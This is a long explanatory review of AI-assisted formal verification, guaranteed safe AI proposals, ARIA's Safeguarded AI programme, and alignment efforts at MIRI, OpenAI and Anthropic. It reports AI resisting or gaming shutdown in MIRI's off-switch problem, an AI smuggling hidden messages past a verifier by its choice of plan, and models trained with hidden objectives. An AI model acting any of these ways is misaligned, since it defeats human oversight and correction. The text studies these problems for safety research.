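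The 38 papers may still be correct. The Lean code usually proves an intermediate result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it proved more. But a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily make a mistake like the one VIPER's customers made, and assume that the kernel had checked the main claim.

Buzzard also gave an example of a subtly wrong statement. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Lean, the usual type for whole numbers includes 0. If someone forgets to exclude 0, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody will be able to prove the statement and the failure will draw attention to the error.

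Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI system had to formalise a deliberately false claim, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system wrote the claim in Lean but declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a provable theorem. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of this useless theorem.

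Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a commercial reason to stress the need for expert help. Still, the studies they cite suggest that such errors are common. One AI agent wrote Lean statements of which 89.5 percent compiled but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. In another test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the data store etcd keeps its servers in agreement. Claude produced a model close to the one in the appendix of a well-known paper on the underlying protocol. Claude's model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

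Several partial remedies exist. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program called a comparator to confirm that Claude had proved the same statement as the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts check. This works only if a trusted statement already exists. The company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, but the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem.

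That is reasonable evidence in mathematics, where a wrong definition of a complicated object would usually make a precise theorem about the object false. It is weaker evidence for software, because a specification that is too weak is easier to satisfy than the right one. The more promising approach there is to start from something that already has an independent meaning, as Theorem did with the Rocq textbook and again with the fuzz tests. Tolmach and Klaus also recommend running the formal model and the real program on the same inputs, which is how the researchers tested Claude's Python interpreter.

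Keles proposes that people stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and always name the property proved. Cohn asked for much the same in 1989. Keles argues that the need is greater now. Proofs used to take so much work that few researchers would risk their reputation on a trivial one, and other experts examined the results closely. AI has perhaps multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and there are too few reviewers to keep up.

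### Calls for new funding

The falling cost of proofs has revived the case for funding verification on a large scale. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate proof, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next vulnerability. In its October post, Anthropic similarly argues that verification is urgent because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in existing software. Anthropic also offers grants for large scientific projects, which could include formalising major theorems or improving Lean and Mathlib. Private money has also gone into verification, and Keles reports a steep rise in the number of start-ups in the field.

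Both Galois and Anthropic stand to gain from such spending. Galois's change of mind is still some evidence in favor of it, because Galois had concluded from its own trial in 2025 that the AI agent probably took more time than it saved. The technical part of the argument is much stronger now than in 1970, when McCarthy asked NASA for three years' funding, because researchers have already applied these methods to widely used code.

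The Orange Book's most secure products failed commercially, which is a reason for caution about the rest. But proofs of existing libraries avoid much of the difficulty, because users keep the same software and someone else can pay for the proof.

Funders would probably achieve more by paying for shared foundations than for more proofs of the kind Claude can already produce. Leip points out that the proof checker and the processor model are one-time costs that many projects can share. An accurate model of multithreaded x86 or Arm would make proofs relevant to far more of the software people use, but no single library has much reason to pay for it. The same is true of carefully reviewed specifications for common file formats and protocols. Britain's research agency ARIA has also had to reconsider what to fund because of AI progress, in a programme that aims to extend such guarantees to AI systems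 acting in the physical world.

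## Guaranteed safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

The AI-written proofs of 2025 and 2026 were about software and mathematics. Some AI safety researchers want similar guarantees about what an advanced AI system will do in the physical world. Two papers, from 2023 and 2024, set out the main proposals. The papers make different claims, though people often treat them as one proposal because they share authors.

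### Provable safety as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. They reasoned that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible.

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI would first discover useful knowledge and algorithms, mostly by training neural networks. It would then rewrite these as ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets its specification. They did not expect to deploy the neural networks, which they thought too messy to verify. Finally, a global standard would require powerful hardware to run only programs with acceptable proofs. Drones, chip factories and other sensitive equipment would make similar checks before acting. People would remain in charge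 of the specifications, and AI would not be allowed to write the proof checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro based their case that no other path exists on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that if something is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They inferred that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way.

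The theorem shows only that if the axioms do not rule out a violation, some situation that fits the axioms contains one. The real machine may never get into that situation. A proof may also exist that no one has found. And a proof covers only what the axioms describe, which was Fetzer's point about physical machines. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that a system could be safe without an explicit proof, but objected that people would then have to act on evidence that an adversary could manipulate. Their objection is a good reason to want proofs, but it does not show that every other approach will fail.

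They also thought it "quite easy" to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a thief who logs in with a stolen password would not violate that specification, and the designers of the security kernels found that secrets could leak through channels their rules did not cover.

### World models and probabilistic guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, described a broader family of approaches. A guaranteed safe AI system has a world model, which describes mathematically how its actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier checks that the system, or each action it proposes, meets the specification according to the world model. The AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands, because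 the verifier acts as a gatekeeper between it and the world.

The guarantee can be probabilistic. Dalrymple and colleagues ranked verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, on which the lower levels are kinds of testing. At level 9 the verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and a conventional proof is the special case where that limit is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommended funding ordinary tests alongside this work.

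A footnote shows how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If a system is proved safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the system should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand and n is 1,000, this bound is only about 37 percent. Raising it to 99 percent requires an ε of about one in 100,000. ε has to come from evidence about the world, because the proof does not supply it. NASA had the same difficulty with SIFT, whose proof did not establish the one-in-a-billion failure rate.

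The world model can also set limits on behaviour without predicting it. A model for a self-driving car might specify only a maximum speed for pedestrians, who could move in any direction. The verifier would then have to show that the car is safe for every movement within that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues preferred this to precise predictions of human behaviour because they doubted that a model of people could be both accurate and understandable.

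### What a safe DNA synthesiser would need

Both papers use the example of machines that make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the machine builds the molecule. The fear is that an AI system could help someone design and order a dangerous virus.

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that design software would reject anything not "provably safe for humans" and that synthesis machines would not run without "a proof of safety". Taken literally, this requires a theory that predicts everything a genetic sequence might do in a human body, and biologists have nothing close to one. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, said the proposal asked for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Another critic, Andrew Dickson, noted that a leading 2022 simulation covered 20 minutes in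 the life of one unusually simple cell.

It is much easier to prove that a DNA synthesiser will refuse to make pathogens on a list. Dalrymple and colleagues included building synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the tasks that people could attempt early. In a toy version, the specification is that the machine never builds a sequence that contains one on the list. If the list contains GATTACA, the machine must refuse CCGATTACATT but may build CCGATTCATT. Existing tools can handle this specification because it is about strings of letters. The proof would also have to cover the software that controls the machine, and someone would have to protect the hardware from tampering.

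Here biologists have to supply only the list and a rule for near matches, but the protection depends heavily on both. A rule that catches only exact copies would be weak, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein and a virus may remain dangerous after small changes. Biologists have to decide how similar is too similar. The proof does not show whether they chose well, and it does not cover new pathogens missing from the list. The specification also needs a second part requiring the machine to fill legitimate orders, since a machine that refuses every order would satisfy the first part.

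Dalrymple and colleagues also gave a more ambitious version, in which an AI system would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. This version allows for some error but still needs a model linking molecular structure to disease.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggested a way to avoid simulating a whole body. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposed comparing every protein that a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect people. She accepted that the test would also block some useful gene therapies, and that a full system built around it was beyond current capabilities.

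The Astrée analyser uses the same strategy, accepting false alarms so that it misses no real errors. But Astrée's developers could start from the published definition of the C language, whereas biologists would have to establish by experiment that their model never misses a dangerous pair. A test of pairs might also miss the viruses that use several proteins together to enter a cell, and it would not detect toxins.

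In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro answered Hatfield-Dodds differently. He said that he and Tegmark had never proposed a system that works out which DNA is safe. In their proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would refuse anything not on it. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of the 2023 paper, but it is a better proposal because the proof requires no biology and the machine refuses unknown pathogens by default.

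This leaves the difficult task to the board, which would have to judge every new sequence researchers want. Hatfield-Dodds had raised this problem in comments on another post, asking how anyone would write a specification for a biology lab that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of the biologist Kevin Esvelt.

### Disputes over the world model

Dickson's 2024 critique named five limitations of formal verification for AI safety. The most basic was that any guarantee would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and only over short periods. His example was the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that the software would run correctly but had no proof that the spacecraft would land.

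Ammann agreed that the guarantees are about a model but replied that a model can be inexact and still reliable. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving an exact figure. This answers the claim that approximate models are useless, but it does not show that anyone can build reliable ones for complicated systems. Ammann mentioned a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann noted that nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's errors.

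Guarantees that cover only a short period can be more useful than Dickson allowed. Ammann described a design in which a simple backup controller can take over from an advanced AI controller. A gatekeeper has to check only that the backup could still rescue the system after the next few steps.

Suppose a tank must stay below 100 degrees. The AI can raise its temperature by at most 5 degrees per step, and after the backup takes over, the tank may warm by another 10 degrees before it cools. If the tank is at 84 degrees, the AI may act, because the tank will reach at most 89, and at most 99 if the backup then takes over. At 86 degrees, the AI could heat the tank to 91, and it could then reach 101 before cooling, so the backup takes over instead. Repeating this check before every step protects the tank indefinitely, but only if the 5-degree and 10-degree limits are true of the real tank.

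Dickson also argued that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prevent a chatbot from spreading misinformation, for instance, a modeller would have to know who will read its answers and what they will do with them. Ammann largely conceded this case, which matters because conversation is one of the main uses of AI. She wrote that the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and is not promising for chatbots.

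In a comment, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the work is feasible, but about all near-future AI when explaining why it matters. Ammann's best answer was that many narrow applications could add up. If the power grid and water supply were secure, a rogue AI or a terrorist could do less damage. This is a good reason to fund the work, but protecting infrastructure is a different goal from controlling the AI itself.

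Dickson also argued that even a perfect model of biology would need detailed measurements of a particular body before it could predict what a virus would do there. Dalrymple and colleagues had acknowledged this problem in a footnote and proposed inferring the missing facts cautiously from observations. Ammann added that a model that gives ranges does not need complete data. But if the ranges are too wide, the verifier cannot rule out harm and has to reject nearly everything. Hatfield-Dodds thought this would usually happen, and called the claim that useful bounds were feasible "risible".

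Dickson's last objection was that a customer cannot tell whether a machine matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Ammann replied that cryptography could tie a proof to a particular system, but agreed that people would also have to trust the hardware. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a file, but not that a factory built the chip as designed. In his later plan for the British programme, Ammann treats this as an open problem.

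### Disputes over the AI

Hatfield-Dodds objected that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He added that a proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant. Ammann and Omohundro mostly agreed, but said their plan did not require verifying the network. An AI would have to submit a proof that each action it proposed was safe, and the gatekeeper would check only the proof.

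This reply answers the objection about size, but Hatfield-Dodds also argued that a separate world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time studying particular threats. Ammann answered that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so others can inspect them. Explicit assumptions are easier to check than hidden ones, as Intel's verifiers found when they turned theirs into automatic tests. But building a formal model takes much more work than listing the main dangers, and the benefits have to justify that work.

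Intel's experience also weakens Hatfield-Dodds's later criticism that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. The guarantee depends on the world model being right, and monitoring can show when the model is wrong.

Even a safe plan could carry a hidden message. If 1,024 plans all pass the verifier, an AI can convey ten bits of information by choosing among them. Ammann proposed requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. This works for problems with a single correct answer, but most engineering problems have many. For those, Ammann suggested that the gatekeeper could limit how much information the choice carries.

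Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that people would settle for AI that only provides tools. He expected machine learning to outperform ordinary software at the tasks machine learning does best. And someone could turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer.

Omohundro replied that AI without goals of its own could solve any problem people want solved, provided it accepted only formal specifications and returned solutions with proofs. This is hard to believe, because experts needed several attempts to specify a program that rearranges line breaks, and much of what people ask of AI is far less precise. Omohundro also admitted that models small enough to run on a phone might soon be able to cause harm, which would make it harder for governments to control AI through large data centres.

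Omohundro blamed past scepticism for some of the world's insecure software. He wrote that the 1979 paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had "set back computer science by decades". The paper may have discouraged some researchers, but the US government kept funding security kernels after it appeared, and the resulting products failed largely for lack of buyers.

### How the predictions have turned out

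The advocates' forecasts were most accurate on theorem proving. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to automate it "soon", because finding a proof is a search and a checker can immediately verify the result. They pointed out that dividing a proof into parts greatly shrinks the search. A proof consisting of 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion possibilities, but if it splits into two independent halves of 20 choices each, there are only about two million to search.

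*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, August 2024) reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of human PhDs in about two years. The forecast came true on time. By October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 software libraries, and AI systems had formalised some of the hardest proofs in mathematics.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that the success rate for automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. He also reported that AI could write new code with a proof in 82 percent of test cases in the verification language Dafny, but only 27 percent in Lean. His team was also applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

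Other hopes were too optimistic. Goldhaber and Omohundro sketched a good scenario in which groups adapt an open AI model in 2025 to produce verified software and hardware, and the world's software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear". It is unfair to judge this scenario as a firm forecast, but it was far from what happened. In October 2026 Anthropic still described most software as "riddled with bugs".

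The clearest test of a physical guarantee is a bet on whether anyone will design a mechanical lock and prove that it can't be picked. Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed designing one, and Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that nobody would. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced such a design and made at least three copies of the lock by the end of 2026. Otherwise, Goldhaber wins if experts try and fail to pick the lock by the end of 2027.

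At those odds, Goldhaber would break even on average if his chance of winning was about 9 percent. He later put his chance below 10 percent because no relevant project had started in six months. One lock is a small sample, and few people had much reason to work on it. But a lock is far simpler than a DNA synthesiser, and an advocate who knew the field had hoped for faster progress.

Dickson's record is harder to judge because he gave few dates. He predicted that AI would not greatly help produce guarantees against serious AI threats until artificial superintelligence arrived, if ever. If AI-assisted hacking counts as a serious threat, this prediction is probably wrong, because AI has already made proofs of software security much easier to produce. But Dickson was thinking mainly of biological weapons, misinformation and loss of control, and the prediction has not failed for those.

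He was also right that modelling and specification would remain harder than proving theorems, which he accepted AI would get better at. Ammann expected AI assistants to help soon with these harder problems too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding surprising cases that the model handles badly. AI has begun to write specifications, as in some of the 2026 proofs. But those specifications describe software and processors, which people designed and documented, so they are weak evidence of how well AI can model disease or human behaviour.

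### ARIA's £59 million programme

The largest practical attempt at guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David "davidad" Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. On ARIA's website he argued that promising test results are not enough when the stakes are high. He wanted to use general-purpose AI to build specialised systems with quantitative guarantees.

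The first programme plan appeared in early 2024, and work began that summer. One part of the programme would develop the mathematical language and software for world models and proofs. Another would train AI systems to use these tools, and a third would apply the results to real problems.

According to Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This success was then meant to help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The second step was a political forecast that did not follow from the first. The Orange Book had already shown that a government can define a high standard of proof without creating much demand for it.

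In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the second phase of the programme's machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million, about 30 percent of the programme's budget. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that commercial AI could probably soon do much of what the specialised team was meant to achieve. After he told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

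Later events support the decision. Within a year, researchers were using general-purpose models to write millions of lines of proof. The cancellation therefore shows that even a leading advocate had underestimated how soon AI would be able to write the proofs, not that AI-assisted proof had failed. It also shows that the agency was willing to drop a plan before spending the money.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections that parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, now make over the internet. He cited the American HACMS programme, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

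ARIA (2026) announced in April that Dalrymple had handed the programme to Ammann after almost three years as director. Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser, and Ammann had helped run the programme since before its launch, so the handover is not evidence of a break with the original ideas.

The revised plan does change the goal. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper approach had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It would apply its work first to cybersecurity and later to physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices. This sets back Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal more than Dalrymple's, because theirs depends on a global standard that stops powerful hardware from running unproved code, whereas a verified firewall is useful even if nobody else adopts one.

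Most of the work on tools addresses the problems that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds emphasised. ARIA is paying for a common mathematical language that can describe software, physical motion, chance and unknown quantities in one model. It also wants a database that many AI agents can use at once and that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Other teams are studying how people can review specifications and assumptions, which Ammann identified as the part of the trusted base that needs the most human attention.

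For systems that include neural networks, the programme is interested in certificates that are hard to find but easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles down, like the decreasing quantity Turing used to show that a program stops. If a controller halves its error at every step, the square of the error falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, which proves that the error shrinks towards zero. For a complicated controller, an AI could propose such a function and a small trusted program could check it. The reliability of the result would still depend on how accurately the equations describe the physical system.

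The new focus makes success more likely, but success would provide less evidence on the original question of whether a gatekeeper can safely control a powerful AI acting in the physical world. A verified firewall would mainly confirm that proof can improve software security, as HACMS and the library proofs have already suggested. Private companies are now paying for proofs about software, so ARIA's money will probably make the most difference in modelling, where companies have less reason to invest.

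Ammann wants each application to be potentially worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but expects the most important ones to come from other people after the programme ends. That expectation may well be right, since NASA's grant to McCarthy helped produce a proof system whose main benefits came much later. Such a delay would also make the programme hard to judge by its deadline, the end of 2027.

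Her plan leaves several questions open, including whether frontier models will remain steerable through 2030 and who will maintain the tools afterwards. In May 2026 work on the tools was fully funded, but the programme still had money to allocate for applications. By September, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed Safeguarded AI under a broader research area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere", and funding was still open.

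## Other alignment programmes with ambitious goals

Guaranteed safe AI borrows directly from program verification. Other groups have tried different ways of solving large parts of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied the theory of ideal decision-makers, and OpenAI set up a Superalignment team. Anthropic and Google DeepMind tried to work out how neural networks compute their answers, while the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for a substitute for proof. Only OpenAI and Anthropic set target dates, both for 2027.

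### MIRI's agent foundations

MIRI, a Californian non-profit, published a research agenda in December 2014. In 2016 it added the name "agent foundations" to distinguish this agenda from a second one (note to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein argued that tests could not justify confidence in an AI smarter than people, because it might find strategies its designers had never imagined. They described an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

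Before anyone built a safe AI, Soares and Fallenstein wanted a precise description of the problem it should solve. Their model was Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess, in which an ideal player searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea explains what practical chess programs approximate.

One of their problems was how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. Suppose an AI system picks whichever outcome has the highest score, with 10 for finishing its task and 0 for being off. It will try to keep people away from the switch. If the designers raise the score for being off to 20, it will press the switch itself. Making the scores equal removes both incentives, but then the system has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into any new software it writes. The best available fix was of this kind, and Soares and Fallenstein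 called it only a partial solution.

Another problem was assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to work out. MIRI's best-known result, summarised in its *Research*, is an algorithm for this called logical induction. It treats each claim as a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the share's price as the probability. Suppose each claim is that a particular distant digit of pi is 7, so about one in ten is true. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader who kept selling one share of each claim would make an average of 20 cents a share, and the total profit would grow without limit. The algorithm sets prices so that no reasonably fast trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profit, so the price has to move towards 10 cents. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but like Shannon's tree it defines what a practical method should approximate.

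The agenda also dealt with proof. An AI that improves itself has to judge whether its smarter successor will be safe, and Soares and Fallenstein thought this might need something like formal verification. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. An AI therefore cannot use its own logic to certify a successor that reasons the same way. Soares and Fallenstein cited the Orange Book and Britain's interim Defence Standard 00-55 as precedents for using formal logic in critical systems, though neither was an encouraging example. They left program verification out of the agenda because other researchers were already studying it.

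Soares and Fallenstein set a goal but made hardly any forecast and gave no deadline. They expected some progress soon but said it was less clear whether anyone could fully solve the problems. They also accepted that the work might turn out to be irrelevant.

By 2017 MIRI had moved its main effort to a separate and mostly secret project, which aimed to find a basis for AI that did not rely on the usual way of training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed". MIRI was still supporting its work on agent foundations, which this judgment did not cover, and praised two new results from it in the same post. Soares did not know whether the secret project had failed because of the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Outsiders can't tell either, because MIRI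 published little about the project.

Agent foundations ended at MIRI for a different reason. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before smarter-than-human AI arrived (MIRI 2024). In a poll of most of its researchers a few months earlier, the median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. The agent-foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI (2024) explained in its newsletter that Soares and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Abram Demski (2024), a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

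MIRI closed this programme because it was too slow. Nobody had shown that its problems were unsolvable. A reader who commented on the January announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their lack of success was only weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. That seems right, but the purpose of the agenda was to have the theory ready before anyone designed smarter-than-human AI, and MIRI's leaders no longer expected it to be ready in time.

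MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" in its newsletter. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee believed MIRI's internal estimates of whether projects would work had been fairly accurate, but gave no verifiable figures.

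The cost was small by the standards of AI research. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year on all its activities from 2019 to 2024 (MIRI 2025). In November 2026 its website still described alignment research as "a fairly small part" of its work.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) said the company was "not guaranteed to succeed" but was optimistic that a concentrated effort could solve the problem. This was a forecast as well as a goal, though OpenAI attached no probability to it.

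OpenAI's team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then use large amounts of computing power to have it do the rest of the work of aligning a superintelligence. To test its methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the methods detected them. It would consider the problem solved when its evidence and arguments convinced machine-learning and safety researchers. De Millo and colleagues had described mathematicians accepting theorems in much the same way.

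The team's best-known experiment examined whether people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. It trained a strong model on the weak one's answers, including its mistakes, and measured how much of the gap between the two models the strong one recovered. For example, if the weak model scores 60 percent, and the strong one scores 90 percent when trained on correct answers but 75 percent when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half of the gap. With one addition to the training, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks after learning from a model about as capable as GPT-2. This was encouraging, but the researchers could measure it only because they already knew the correct answers, which nobody will have for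 questions beyond human ability.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than eleven months after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that week, and the company reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to this, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. The article's roughly six sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

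The promise was also vague. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year or most of it at the end. A fixed amount would soon have become a small share of the company's resources. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would have been 1.25 percent of the total after four years.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasised testing the models under development more than theories about future ones. OpenAI still has alignment researchers. Its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes a team that studies how people can supervise and correct increasingly intelligent systems. OpenAI has also given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security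 Institute.

The plan's work on automating research has gone better than its work on alignment. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement and stays aligned.

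Leike continued the work at Anthropic. In early 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that aligning systems whose actions people cannot understand was still unsolved, but that he was more optimistic than ever. Anthropic's models had become much better behaved in automated tests during 2025, often after simple changes to their training, and he thought an automated alignment researcher was "in sight". He conceded that his colleagues had made little progress on what he called hard fuzzy tasks, which lack clearly right answers, despite working on them for much of the year.

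Leike argued that researchers could automate much of alignment work without solving that problem first, because they can measure success at many tasks. Anthropic took this approach in an August 2026 study of automated fixes for alignment failures. It chose failures that public benchmarks already measured, partly because people might not notice an automated researcher's mistakes on tasks that are hard to supervise. A reader of Leike's post objected that many copies of one model will tend to make the same errors and so fail to correct each other. The identical programs on SIFT's processors had the same weakness.

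OpenAI closed the team before anyone could tell whether its methods would work. The team's record is therefore strong evidence about how long a company may keep a promise, but weaker evidence about how hard alignment is. The original deadline is seven months away, but OpenAI's description of what it does not know suggests it will miss the goal.

### Interpretability and the 2027 goal

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a neural network to find out how it reaches its answers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was becoming more powerful faster than people were learning to understand it. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reported that he set Anthropic the goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027.

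Amodei's forecast was more cautious than his 2027 goal. He wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). If Anthropic misses the 2027 goal, his forecast could still be right.

The main difficulty is that a single neuron in a network often responds to many unrelated things. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, tries to separate these by learning a large dictionary of "features", each a pattern across many neurons, and explaining the network's state with as few features as possible. Suppose feature A raises the first of two neurons, feature B raises the second, and feature C raises both equally. If both neurons read 2, either A and B are both active or C is active alone. The autoencoder uses C because that takes one feature instead of two, but A and B may be the features that are actually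 active, even though C reproduces the readings exactly.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice by trying to detect prompts from users with harmful intentions. They compared detectors built from sparse-autoencoder features with a linear probe, a much simpler method that takes a weighted sum of the network's raw internal values. The linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data, on which the feature-based detectors did distinctly worse. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

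This technical failure was narrow. Smith and colleagues already knew what they were looking for, and a probe suits that kind of search. They thought sparse autoencoders might still help researchers discover things they did not know to look for. DeepMind did not give up on interpretability, and the linear probe that succeeded also reads a network's internal values.

Anthropic had some evidence for the more hopeful view. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. The fourth team, which could not see the model's internals or its training data, failed. The exercise shows that investigators can find at least one planted problem, though these teams knew there was something to find.

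The DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda was more doubtful that interpretability could be highly reliable. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he criticised the view, which he had once held, that interpretability was the realistic route to dependable safeguards. He still thought it useful as one defence among several. Nanda later added that Amodei had not gone as far as claiming that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception.

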